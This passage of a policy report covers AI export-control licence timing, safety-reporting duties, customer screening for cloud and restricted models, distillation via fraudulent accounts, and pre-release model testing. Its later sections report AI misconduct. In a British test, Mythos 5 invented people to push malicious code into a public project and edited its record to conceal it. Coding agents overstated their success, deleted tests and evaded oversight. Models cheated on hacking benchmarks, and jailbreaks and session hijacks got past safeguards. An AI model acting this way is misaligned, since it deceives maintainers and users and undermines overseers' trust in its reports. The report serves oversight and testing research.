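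An approaching expiry date may also encourage companies to buy equipment sooner. *Samsung, SK Hynix step up China NAND upgrades* (Wang, 2026) reports that both companies are increasing equipment spending at their Chinese plants through 2027, even as their future access to Western tools becomes less predictable. Strong demand for memory chips could explain this on its own, but a company that fears losing its licence next year has good reason to buy as much as it can this year, which is the opposite of what the controls are meant to achieve.

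### When a data centre changes its customers

Under BIS's November 2026 rule on rented computing power, a licence can become necessary long after the chips have arrived. If a foreign data centre later crosses the threshold of 12,000,000 TPP (about 760 H100 chips) for Chinese and other covered customers, its owner or operator must get a licence. Morrison Foerster note that this applies even to someone who took no part in the original sale. This is possible because export law counts a change of use or user within one country as a "transfer", even if the chip doesn't move.

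If the Kuala Lumpur operator already rents 700 H100s to a Chinese developer, it needs a licence before it can agree to supply another 300.

A change of ownership is harder to catch. Suppose the operator rents 1,000 chips to a firm in Singapore, and a Beijing company then buys that firm. Nothing changes in the data centre, but the tenant now has a Chinese parent, so the operator apparently needs a licence. The operator might not hear about the purchase for weeks. It breaks no rule until it has "knowledge" of the change, but in the meantime a Chinese-owned company has the computing power that the rule was supposed to deny it.

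The rule is more lenient towards existing arrangements. Data centres that already served such customers above the threshold have 90 days from 19 November 2026, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence "or face future export restrictions". Many of these operators had relied on BIS's 2009 opinion on cloud computing, a government assurance that has since gone out of date.

Operators have to obtain the licence within the 90 days, not just apply for it. The normal review can take 90 days, and longer if officials inspect the site, so an operator that applied in the first week could still miss the deadline. The threat of export restrictions is also much stronger for a company that plans to buy more chips than for one that already has all the chips it wants, which would mostly worry about spare parts and software.

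In 90 days, 10,000 H100s running at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed would perform about 3 × 10^25 operations, three times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. A Chinese developer renting that many chips could finish a large training run before the deadline.

The rule also has a conditional 30-day exemption, until 19 December, for shipments already on their way when it took effect. This kind of grace period is much safer, because nobody can add chips to a shipment after it has left.

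Both limits improve on the grace period in the May guidance, which gave "bona fide" data centre operators no deadline for fixing problems (BIS, 2026).

### When developers must update their safety documents

A model can change much faster than a data centre, and the laws on frontier models in California, New York and the EU say when its developer has to report again. These laws impose duties about documents and don't require permission to release a model, so there is no permission to expire. The EU's document duties are in a code of practice from July 2025, which developers may sign as a way of showing that they comply with the AI Act.

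| Instrument | Updates by the calendar | Updates after a change |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Review the safety framework at least once a year; send the state a summary of risks from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | Publish a report before or at the release of a new or "substantially modified" model; publish a materially changed framework, with reasons, within 30 days |
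| New York, RAISE Act (from 2027) | Close to California's | Close to California's |
| EU code of practice | Assess the framework at least every 12 months; update reports on the most capable models at least every six months, with exceptions | Update the model report when its case for safety no longer holds; send updates to the AI Office within five business days |

Developers also have to report serious incidents within 15 days in California, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York gives them 72 hours.

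The EU code has the most useful list of triggers for updating a report. A signatory must do so if, for example, further training or new tools have made the model materially more capable, people have begun to use it in a materially different way, or a serious incident has cast doubt on the original reasoning. If the developer makes the change deliberately, it must finish the new risk assessment before customers get the changed model. This is close to requiring a fresh review, though the developer conducts it. The code also lets a developer acting in good faith deliver the full report up to 15 business days after release if it first supplies an interim version.

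California's law leaves more to the developer. It doesn't define how much modification is "substantial". Developers have 30 days after changing a framework to publish it, so a company could apparently relax its rules, release a model under the relaxed version and tell the public up to a month later. Ziosi and colleagues list the level of detail in these frameworks among the choices California still has to make. A vague enough framework would never need updating, because no new fact could contradict it.

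### Late and missing reports

The best-documented undelivered assurances are voluntary promises. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, leading AI companies promised to assess severe risks before deployment and to be open about how they did so.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025 and published a short safety document, called a "model card", 22 days later, on 16 April. Google said this was because the March version was experimental. In an open letter in August, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its Seoul promise.

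OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a safety report and said the model didn't need one because it was not a frontier model. xAI promised a final version of its safety framework by 10 May 2025 and published it on 20 August, 102 days late. It released Grok 4 in July and published the model card six weeks later, also on 20 August.

The companies suffered some bad publicity and carried on selling the models. No authority had granted a clearance that could be suspended. SB 53 would now make some of these excuses harder to use. It defines a frontier model by computing power, so a developer can't exclude a model just by declaring that it is not at the frontier. Its definition of deployment exempts access given mainly for development or evaluation, and a public chatbot labelled "experimental" would fit that exemption poorly. But the penalty for a late report is at most $1 million, which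 a large developer might be willing to pay to launch before a rival.

Companies can also fail to deliver a promised safeguard. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without the protections that OpenAI's own framework required for models with that level of cyber ability. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that the protections applied only to models that could also work on their own for long periods. Whoever was right, a company has a big advantage in such a dispute when it writes the promise itself and interprets it after the release.

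### What happens when shares don't arrive

Stock markets deal with failure to deliver much more firmly. A short seller sells shares it does not own, hoping to buy them back later for less, and has to borrow shares to give to the buyer. Under Regulation SHO, which the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) began to apply in 2005, a broker can accept a short sale only if it has borrowed the shares, has arranged to borrow them, or has reasonable grounds to believe it can borrow them in time. The broker's belief is an assurance that may turn out to be wrong, like an exporter's promise about future users.

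If a short seller does not deliver the shares by the settlement date, the clearing firm that handles the trade must buy or borrow them before the market opens on the next business day. Market makers and some other sellers get two more days. If the firm misses the deadline, it and the brokers that clear through it must borrow shares, or arrange to, before selling that stock short again. This restriction lasts until the firm has bought the missing shares and received them, and it takes effect without a decision by an SEC official.

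The early version was much weaker. It forced a purchase only after 13 days and only in stocks with large and persistent failures, and it made an exception for options market makers, who sell shares to hedge their trades. In *Failure Is an Option*, Evans, Geczy and colleagues (2009) studied one options market maker's transactions from before Regulation SHO. They found that when shares were hard to borrow, the firm usually chose to fail to deliver rather than borrow them, because failing was cheaper.

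The SEC tightened the rule in the autumn of 2008. Its economists then found that average daily failures had dropped by about 57%, from 1.1 billion shares to about 0.5 billion. The number of stocks with persistent failures fell from roughly 582 in July 2008 to 63 in March 2009. The tighter rule probably caused much of the drop, but not all of it, since at about the same time the market was crashing and the SEC removed the market makers' exception and briefly banned short sales of financial stocks.

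The harm done by the missing shares is less clear. Fotak, Raman and Yadav (2014), in *Fails-to-Deliver, Short Selling, and Market Quality*, examined 1,492 stocks between 2005 and 2008 and found that more failures to deliver led to easier trading and more accurate prices. They found no evidence that these failures had brought down financial firms in the 2008 financial crisis. AI regulators could likewise get every safety report on time without making any model safer.

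The comparison does not extend to the remedy. Shares are interchangeable, so buying replacements on the open market fully repairs a failed delivery. Nobody can buy a missing evaluation of Grok 4 that way, and publishing a report late does not bring back weights that people have already downloaded. A clearing house also knows overnight exactly how many shares are missing, while people can argue for months about whether a safety report is complete.

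The automatic bar on the next transaction would be easier to copy. A law could bar a developer with an overdue report from releasing another model until it delivers the report. This would matter far more than a $1 million penalty to a company that launches a model every few months, and officials would only have to check a date. SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU code all lack such a rule.

### How quickly a clearance goes out of date

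In November 2026 METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reported that the "time horizon" of leading models was doubling about every 3.6 months. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that a model can complete half the time. If the trend continues, the time horizon grows over t months by a factor of

2^(t ÷ 3.6)

| Time since review | Growth in task length | A duty with this interval |
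|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.2-fold | Publishing a changed framework in California |
| 3 months | 1.8-fold | California's summaries of risks from internal use |
| 6 months | 3.2-fold | The EU code's updates on the most capable models |
| 12 months | 10-fold | Yearly reviews of frameworks in California and the EU |

These figures describe growth across successive frontier models. A single model's weights do not change after release, so a model that passed a review in January is not ten times as capable a year later. The growth matters for two other kinds of clearance.

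An approval can go out of date when it covers a whole class, such as "any model this developer builds under its current framework". The framework may stay the same while the models built under it improve tenfold in a year, and the original reviewer will not have seen the newer ones.

The other is approval that relies on a safeguard, because attackers can use newer models too. Suppose, with invented figures, that a skilled person needs 20 hours to break the filters on a cleared model, and that the best AI available to attackers can do 10-hour tasks half the time. The filters have a twofold margin, which would be gone in 3.6 months. With a margin of m, the time left in months is

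3.6 × log2(m)

A fourfold margin lasts 7.2 months. For a margin to last a full year, the filters would have to withstand about 100 hours of skilled work on the day of the review. A regulator could therefore let developers with stronger safeguards renew less often, which would reward them for building those safeguards.

The calculation is rough. METR's tasks are mostly about software, and Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that the recent acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where computers can easily check the answers. Filters that block help with cyberattacks may therefore weaken faster than those for biological weapons. Defenders also get better models, which they can use to repair the filters.

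An unchanged model can still become more dangerous if somebody connects it to new tools, finds a better way of prompting it or gives it more computing power per question. This usually happens more slowly than one model replaces another. The EU code reflects a similar view by waiving the six-monthly update for models that have not changed.

The tests also go out of date. METR's *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026) explains that most tasks in its original measure took people eight hours or less, so it had to add longer ones as models improved. By November, public models could handle tasks of up to 27 hours. A regulator that renewed a clearance by repeating last year's test might be unable to tell new models apart because they all got nearly full marks.

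### Renewal by the calendar and renewal by event

A calendar deadline is easy to enforce because officials can see that a report due on 30 June has not arrived, without arguing about whether an important change has taken place. But the deadline has no connection to when a danger appears. Amazon's researchers bypassed the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5 within three days of its release, so even a monthly renewal would have come too late.

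Renewing clearances more often also takes more staff. If a regulator had 200 clearances and each renewal took one person two weeks, it would need about nine staff to renew them yearly and about 35 to renew them quarterly. A regulator that couldn't hire enough people would either let clearances lapse, which would shut down safe services, or renew them without checking properly.

Renewal triggered by an event focuses reviews on cases where something has changed, but it usually relies on the licence holder to report the change. A developer has to decide whether a modification is "substantial", and a data centre operator has to ask a profitable tenant who the tenant's owners are. Both have reasons to conclude that nothing important has changed.

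Assurances are best reviewed whenever certain events occur, so that changes are caught quickly, and by a fixed date in case an event is missed. The EU code does this for the most capable models. The events work best as triggers when somebody other than the licence holder can see them. A change of ownership often appears in a company register, and an outside researcher can report a way round a safeguard, as Amazon's did. But when a developer gives an existing model more computing power for each question, outsiders may notice only that its answers have improved.

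## Screening the people who use cloud computing and restricted models

Officials who license chips and testers who examine models don't vet most of the people who will use them. A hospital's security team and a ransomware gang can rent the same chips and ask the same model the same question. Suppliers can try to tell them apart by screening customers, as banks do to catch money launderers. Banks call this "know your customer" (KYC).

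Suppose a six-person security firm in Nairobi wants a model that will help it break into its clients' computers, with their permission, to find weak points. A full screening has six steps:

| Step | What the supplier asks | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Is this a real firm, and is the applicant who they claim to be? | Stolen documents or payment cards |
| Ownership | Who ultimately controls the firm? | A shell company with no visible link to its parent |
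| Purpose | What will the firm use the model for? | A lie, or a true answer that later changes |
| Risk tier | How much access does that purpose need? | Too much access for a bad customer, or too little for a good one |
| Monitoring | Does the firm's use match its stated purpose? | Misuse spread thinly over many accounts |
| Withdrawal | Should the firm lose access? | The user opens another account |

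Purpose is especially hard to check in security work because a paid tester and a criminal make many of the same requests. The tester has permission from the owner of the target system, but the provider can't confirm that from the requests alone.

### Washington's unfinished rules for cloud customers

In January 2024 BIS proposed making American cloud companies carry out the first two steps for foreign customers. Each company would have needed a written, risk-based "Customer Identification Program", according to Kelley Drye's *Commerce Proposes KYC and Other Cybersecurity Requirements on Cloud Services*. Miller & Chevalier's *Trade Compliance Flash* says the duty would have extended to foreign resellers and covered customers' "beneficial owners", the people who ultimately own or control them.

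Cloud companies would also have had to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. They would have had a year after the rule became final to set up their programmes, according to the legal news site Mondaq. *Know Your Cloud Customer* (Egan, Simon and colleagues, 2024) describes "special measures" that would have let BIS ban or restrict cloud deals with particular foreigners, or in particular countries, after finding abuse. Otherwise, a customer would have needed the cloud company's approval, not the government's.

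The comment period closed on 29 April 2024, and BIS appears never to have issued a final rule. The proposal was based on two executive orders. On 20 January 2025, President Trump revoked the later one, which had called for the reports on AI training.

The Remote Access Security Act would go further by giving the Commerce Department power to license remote use. Foreign entities would need an export licence to reach controlled technology through a cloud network, according to Bloomberg Government's *BGOV Bill Analysis* (2026). In BillTrack50's summary, the bill's definition of remote access covers a foreign person who connects to an item from a different location, if the access poses a serious national security risk. The bill could therefore cover chips rented inside the United States, which the November 2026 rule seems to miss.

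The House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*. The bill then went to the Senate Banking Committee and was still there in August, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 2683 (119th) Passage Likelihood*. A Senate version from December 2025 went to the same committee. Both will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress acts.

The two measures would work better together, because a licence that depends on a customer's nationality is only as reliable as the check on that nationality. Anthropic cut off its American users in June because it had no such check. If Congress passed only the licensing power, cloud companies could face the same problem.

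### How Anthropic and OpenAI clear their users

AI developers have also built their own screening programmes. The narrowest is Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which began in April 2026 with about 50 organisations. The launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, which had to meet security requirements before getting access. The company picked organisations whose software many others rely on. For most of them, it estimates that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

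The Nairobi firm would not qualify for that, but it could apply to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, which relaxes the filters on cyber work in three tiers. OpenAI has a similar programme called Daybreak, formerly Trusted Access for Cyber, with Blue and Red tiers. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* describes a third programme, for life scientists. Several of these programmes regulate API keys, the passwords that let a customer's software use a model.

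| Programme | Who can apply | What applicants show or attest | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Identity; secure logins; API keys replaced every seven days | Decision usually within two days |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations | Also background checks, company-controlled devices and proof of testing work | 75 users; two-week target, now running late |
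| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations that test systems such as power grids | Also authority to test such systems, and what the lower tier blocks | 25 users; reviewed with the US government |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Organisations and adults | Identity and planned work; individuals need a physical security key | Own staff only; standard filters on the newest models |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | Security expertise and planned work | Own staff only; the strongest cyber model needs separate approval |
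| OpenAI, biology research | Organisations whose mission fits the research | Misconduct policies, controls on insiders, a named person in charge | Approved uses only; misuse reported within 24 hours |

The Nairobi firm needs Red Team Access. If it has neither a recognised accreditation nor a recent public credit for finding a flaw, it must have been registered for at least a year, employ two certified testers and produce a recent test report or client reference. The approval covers only work on the firm's own systems. Since its whole business is work for clients, it has to apply again to use the model for that work.

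Neither company's public pages set a fixed term for approval, which lasts as long as the customer meets the conditions. Under OpenAI's contract for cyber customers, they must report any material change in what they told the company, and failing to do so is a breach. According to OpenAI's troubleshooting guide, an individual who removes the required security key can lose approval automatically and has to verify their identity again. A missing key can be detected automatically, but OpenAI would probably have to rely on the Nairobi firm to report that a hostile investor had bought it.

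Anthropic keeps the data of customers in its cyber programme for monitoring by default, though some organisations are exempt for internal work. OpenAI forbids customers to resell their access and can suspend them at its sole discretion. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* describes the measures as "not expected to prevent all potential misuse".

Access for biologists is less developed. Anthropic's Fable models block professional biology questions, and the programme it set up with the US government has only just begun to enrol people to use the stronger Mythos models (Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists*). OpenAI offers its specialised model GPT-Rosalind to approved business customers and to academic laboratories at American universities (OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*).

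### Fake, stolen and resold accounts

Most of the evidence on whether screening works comes from ordinary accounts, which are much easier to get than a place in these programmes. Anthropic does not sell access in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere. Its own reports show that Chinese developers gained access anyway, on a very large scale, mainly to train their models on Claude's answers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) made the first large disclosure in February, and its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) followed in September.

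| Developer | Period | Exchanges with Claude | Fraudulent accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax | Disclosed February 2026 | Over 16 million | About 24,000 |
| Alibaba | May to July 2026 | Over 151 million | Nearly 5,000 in the first of two main pools |
| Moonshot | May to July 2026 | Over 23 million | 5,380 in one network |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July 2026 | Over 12.1 million | No figure published |
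| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July 2026 | Over 3.4 million | 273 over ten of those days |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April 2026 | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 |

The five later campaigns total about 190 million exchanges, roughly 12 times the February figure. Copying may well have grown, but the figures cover different periods and Anthropic had also improved its detection.

Accounts used in a coordinated campaign can each look ordinary. In June Anthropic told two senators that people linked to Alibaba had used about 25,000 fake accounts for 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June, according to a Taiwanese news report, 蕃新聞's *數萬假帳號發動「蒸餾攻擊」！OpenAI 與 Anthropic 齊防中企剽竊* (2026). That averages about 26 exchanges per account per day, which a keen programmer could easily match. A supplier that checks accounts one at a time would miss this, so it has to link them, for example through shared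 payment details or synchronised timing.

Bans often didn't hold. When Anthropic closed Alibaba's first pool of accounts, its traffic quickly moved to the second. One reselling network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and replaced those that Anthropic banned. This means e is low in the earlier formula, because few refusals hold when a new account costs so little.

Other users got past the ownership and identity checks. MiniMax set up its own reselling service through a shell company with no obvious link to it. Another reseller's account served more than a dozen unrelated customers, one of whom used Claude to draft a grant application for research on live orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox. Checking the account holder's passport would at best have identified the reseller.

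Criminals also stole an API key from a hacking victim and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. No check on the rightful customer would have prevented this. Anthropic's seven-day limit on keys would have stopped the thieves within a week, unless they could steal the replacement key too.

Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, so its figures need some corroboration. In September 2026 the NSA, CISA and FBI named six Chinese developers in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*. The agencies described copying from OpenAI, Google and xAI models as well, and software that switches to another route when a supplier blocks one. According to Just Security, a law and policy journal, OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek's staff had found ways around its restrictions. The agencies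 may have relied partly on the companies' own data, but it is hard to doubt that some Chinese developers have copied US models and evaded attempts to block them.

Some Chinese companies can get access legally. The Financial Times reported in July that OpenAI and Google were supplying the Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, according to 蕃新聞. The sales were legal, even though the Pentagon lists all three parent companies as linked to China's military. Screening could therefore identify such customers correctly and still let them in, though a supplier that knows who its customers are can at least monitor what they do.

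### When the customer really is a scientist

The September report also describes a researcher outside the United States who used Claude for several weeks to study how bird flu adapts to mammals. The researcher hid behind an American server and an anonymous email address. Anthropic's filters worked better than the screening in this case. They blocked this kind of work on its better models, so the researcher used two weak ones, which the company thinks gave limited help.

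In two cases involving toxins, Anthropic's filters let most of the work through by design, because the same research could produce painkillers or poisons. The company eventually banned the accounts for connecting from unsupported regions, a rule that would also have excluded harmless chemists there. When it searched 30 days of activity linked to hostile states' institutions, it found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science.

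Anthropic concludes that trusted-user programmes are the only safe way to offer its strongest biology abilities. It is probably right about the limits of filters, which can't detect a user's intentions. But an identity check would have confirmed that the bird flu researcher worked in a credible institutional setting without showing what the institution wanted the results for.

The best evidence for strict screening is that Anthropic has seen no attempts to copy Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which only approved users could access. The three agencies say that Moonshot took significant data from Fable 5, which was open to the public. A few hundred vetted organisations are also far easier to monitor than millions of accounts. However, Anthropic's report would not include any attempts that went undetected.

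Stronger protection at one company can also push misuse towards another. Fable's safeguards led Zhipu to give up trying to copy the model's cyber abilities. Zhipu's staff switched to an older Claude model and a rival American developer's best model, which they judged to be less protected.

### What a count of banned accounts leaves out

The number of accounts a supplier bans doesn't show what share of the fraudulent ones it caught, because 24,000 bans could be 90% of them or 9%. If bans double the next year, misuse may have doubled or detection may have improved. The count also doesn't show how many people were involved, since one network can hold 20,000 accounts. Anthropic describes its published cases as the most notable ones, not typical misuse, so they don't show how common misuse is. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the disclosures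 don't measure how widespread distillation is in China.

To estimate how many fraudulent accounts they miss, suppliers could use a method that biologists use to count fish. Suppose, with invented figures, that one detector uses payment details and flags 1,000 fraudulent accounts, while another uses patterns in the prompts and flags 800. If 400 accounts are on both lists, the second detector flagged 40% of the accounts that the first one did. If it flags 40% of all fraudulent accounts, there are 800 ÷ 0.4 = 2,000 in total. Together, the two detectors flagged 1,400, so they missed about 600.

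The estimate of missed fraudsters is reliable only if the two detectors are independent. Careless fraudsters will probably be caught by both while careful ones evade both, so the true number missed would be higher than the estimate. A supplier could also hire testers to open fraudulent accounts and count how many go undetected. Either figure would be more informative than a count of bans, but the companies' threat reports include neither.

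### The defenders who are left out

Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers will need the most advanced cyber tools. After the June expansion, Glasswing had about 200 members, at most about 0.1% of that number. The Cyber Verification Program has since widened access to Mythos models, but its requirements still favour established firms. If the Nairobi company is eight months old and has no accreditation or published finds, it can't get Red Team Access, however good its staff are.

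OpenAI's contract adds a financial risk that a large company, such as a bank, can absorb more easily than a small one. If any use of a customer's credentials breaks the terms, the customer must cover third parties' resulting losses, and the usual limits on the customer's liability do not apply.

Defenders outside the United States face extra obstacles. Daybreak isn't available in every region. The technology news site DIGIT reported that some international Glasswing partners were still waiting for Mythos 5 when Anthropic restored Fable 5 in July. Anthropic has also offered up to $15 million in credits, which help small public bodies with the cost, but only to American state, local and tribal governments (StateScoop's *Anthropic launches $15M cyber defense program*).

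Screening also makes customers give up some privacy. Individuals have to show a government identity document and may have to take a live selfie. The conversations a provider keeps can be more sensitive than the identity document, because a security team's questions may reveal unpatched vulnerabilities in its employer's systems. Monitoring these conversations produces useful intelligence. For example, Anthropic learned from one toxin researcher's conversations that the work belonged to a state programme. But it could learn as much about an honest company's unpublished research.

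The three agencies also advise developers to subtly alter the answers their models give suspected copiers. A customer flagged by mistake might then get worse answers without finding out, and so could not complain.

Refused applicants have little recourse. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a security researcher at a large company says they passed the identity check but were still turned down, although Anthropic had approved them at once. Support staff replied that they had no way to escalate the case. This is only one complaint, but OpenAI's guide confirms that support cannot override a decision or explain the checks behind it. OpenAI has also admitted removing some individuals' access after its own technical error, and it made them reapply with no guarantee of approval.

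Private companies therefore decide who counts as a trusted defender, increasingly with the US government, which also helped choose GPT-5.6's preview users. If a foreign bank applied for Specialized Access to test its payment network, its application would be reviewed with the US government. Officials may know that an applicant is a front for a spy agency, which is a good reason to involve them, but they may also prefer that some foreign networks stay easy to break into. An applicant Anthropic rejects can reapply after seven days, but the programme's rules don't provide for an appeal to anyone outside the company.

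## Can a review before release detect an unsafe model?

Screening customers does little good if a model is dangerous whoever uses it, so somebody also has to test the model. Testers can often find out what a model can do by telling it to try, but they have found it much harder to predict what it will do unasked. In the summer of 2026, AI companies and testers disclosed that several models had attacked real organisations during tests of their abilities.

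### How the American and British institutes test models

CAISI, the US Commerce Department's testing body, depends on voluntary agreements with developers. In May 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Developers often give CAISI a version of the model with its safeguards weakened or removed, so that testers can see what it would do for someone who bypassed those safeguards. Specialists from other agencies can take part, sometimes in classified settings, and they give feedback through an interagency group called the TRAINS Taskforce.

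CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, including some of unreleased models. NIST, its parent agency, does not say how many found a serious danger or led a developer to change a model, so the total does not show how well the reviews detect unsafe models.

Britain's AI Security Institute had tested more than 30 models by the end of 2025. It tests models before and after release and gives its findings to developers so they can strengthen their safeguards, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*. Developers take part voluntarily here too. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* reports that the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, defended this arrangement but would not rule out a law requiring tests before release.

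The British institute measures hacking skill by putting an AI agent (a model that works through a task on its own) on a "cyber range", a simulated network with a hidden piece of data to find. Other tests cover a model's ability to help with laboratory experiments, the strength of its safeguards, and abilities it would need to evade human control, such as copying itself.

Reviewers have days or weeks to examine a model, and up to 30 days under the June executive order. In April, the British institute published its findings on Mythos six days after Anthropic announced the model, according to News Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). The same article puts CAISI's 2026 funding at about $10 million, less than the Institute for Progress's estimate of $15 million. It puts the British institute's funding at £360 million, presumably over several years.

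### Flaws found before release, and after it

OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, which operates a web browser on the user's behalf, shows that outside testers can catch some flaws before release and miss others. Before its launch in July 2025, British testers found several universal jailbreaks, and OpenAI strengthened its filters between rounds of testing. CAISI also had early access, but it found two more flaws only after the launch. Combined with a trick for hijacking the model, these flaws let an attacker take over a user's session in about half of attempts. OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day.

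In September 2025, Anthropic described how both institutes had attacked successive versions of the classifiers on its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models. One universal jailbreak led the company to restructure its safeguards instead of fixing a single flaw. In the closest case from 2026, CAISI tested Fable 5's new classifier before the model returned in July.

These successes all concern safeguards, which are the easiest part of a model to review. Testers can readily see whether a jailbreak has produced a forbidden answer, and a developer can often repair a filter without retraining the model. Even so, the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says its testers found vulnerabilities in every system they tried. They needed 40 times as much expert effort to break one model as another released six months earlier. Narayan told Computer Weekly that the aim was to fix such vulnerabilities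 before systems are widely used. But if every model has vulnerabilities, a reviewer can't refuse every model that has them, and has to decide how much effort it should take to break one.

Government testers made their most serious discovery after release. On 25 July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute began comparing two cyber ranges, using seven models in 122 runs. It gave the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers to see what a capable attacker could do. According to the institute's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of those runs, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

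In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to slip malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people and used them to press the project's maintainer to accept the code. When somebody challenged the code in public, Mythos 5 edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and the institute found no resulting harm.

By then Anthropic had been supplying Mythos 5 to partners for seven weeks, with a two-week interruption. Simon Willison, a software developer, found it "entirely unsurprising" that agents with open internet access and no cyber filters attacked real targets. That is a fair criticism of the set-up, and customers get the models with the filters on. But his criticism doesn't explain why nobody had warned the partners that Mythos 5 might invent people to get its code approved.

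### Rare faults and short reviews

Mythos 5 overstepped in 9 of its 43 runs, or 21%, and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35, or about 3%. A tester who had tried GPT-5.6 Sol only a few times would probably have seen nothing wrong. If a fault appears in a share p of runs, the chance of seeing it at least once in n runs is

1 − (1 − p)^n

| True rate of the fault | Chance of seeing it in 10 runs | In 100 runs | In 3,000 runs |
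|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 35 | 25% | 94% | Almost 100% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 10% | 95% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.01% | 0.1% | 3% |

A model that performs a million tasks a day would show even the rarest of these faults about ten times a day. The formula also assumes that the runs are independent, but in the British test they were not, because later agents found and used accounts that an earlier agent had left behind.

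Examining the transcripts may be a greater obstacle than computing power. The runs in which Anthropic's models attacked outside systems lasted between 10 and 34 hours each. If each run took 20 hours, a tester could finish 3,000 in 30 days by running about 83 at a time. Examining the 3,000 very long transcripts, at an hour each, would then occupy 19 people for a month.

Testers therefore use software to search the transcripts, and the software can miss things too. In July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts for signs that its models had reached the internet during cyber tests, and disclosed three incidents. That search missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth. A later scan covered 481 million transcripts, and its first pass flagged 9.2 million for Claude to review. Anthropic says the later scan found all four incidents again and no others as serious.

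Tests can also show signs of a fault that are too weak to act on. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, only one of them with exercises that rewarded the model for accepting failure when a task was impossible. The version trained without the exercises did slightly worse on the company's alignment tests, but the difference was within the usual variation between training runs. Anthropic released that version because employees found it more usable, a decision the company now calls a mistake.

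Deeper access would help in such cases. To investigate the incidents, Anthropic reran its models from chosen points in the transcripts with altered evidence, and examined their internal activity. An outside tester who can only send prompts cannot examine that activity. But giving an outsider deeper access also creates another possible route for theft. *Secure third party access to frontier AI* (2026), from the British defence think tank RUSI, sets out which risks each kind of access creates.

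### Measuring ability instead of harm

The British institute was measuring hacking skill when it discovered the deception. It had no monitoring designed to watch the agents' conduct and was alerted by a general security warning about data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. If the agent hadn't used Tor, the institute might have recorded whether Mythos 5 solved the exercise without noticing how it had tried.

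Sometimes a test doesn't measure ability well either. In *Every Model Cheats* (July 2026), Kouremetis gave 22 models 23 hacking tasks. On average the models passed 41.5% of them, but 37.1% of those passes involved cheating, such as looking up a published solution. Without the cheated passes, the average was 26.1%. A reviewer who relied on the raw score would have overestimated the models' hacking skill and missed their willingness to break rules.

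Anthropic's tests before release missed Mythos 5's conduct because they never included a cyber exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. When the company built one after the incidents, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. A fault that common would show up within a few runs of the right test, so repeating the old tests would have achieved little.

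Ordinary use produces situations that testers did not plan for. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 real sessions with AI programming agents. About 2% included severe cases of an agent overstating its success, and a similar share included severe cases of an agent evading oversight. One agent deleted a software test it could not convert, then said it had converted the full set. *International AI Safety Report 2026* also warns that pre-release test results do not reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in practice.

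User complaints cover a wider range of situations but are weaker evidence. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* has collected 3,607 reports of misbehaving agents and classes 121 as severe. Nobody has verified the reports, an AI system classified them, and the total number of sessions is unknown, so the collection can suggest new tests but cannot show how often agents misbehave.

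### Weak attempts to bring out an ability

A model can fail a test because the tester didn't give it enough time, tools or computing power. Getting a model's best performance is called elicitation. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that raising the limit on an agent's computing power changes its measured ability, the difficulty of the tasks it can solve and how fast AI appears to be progressing.

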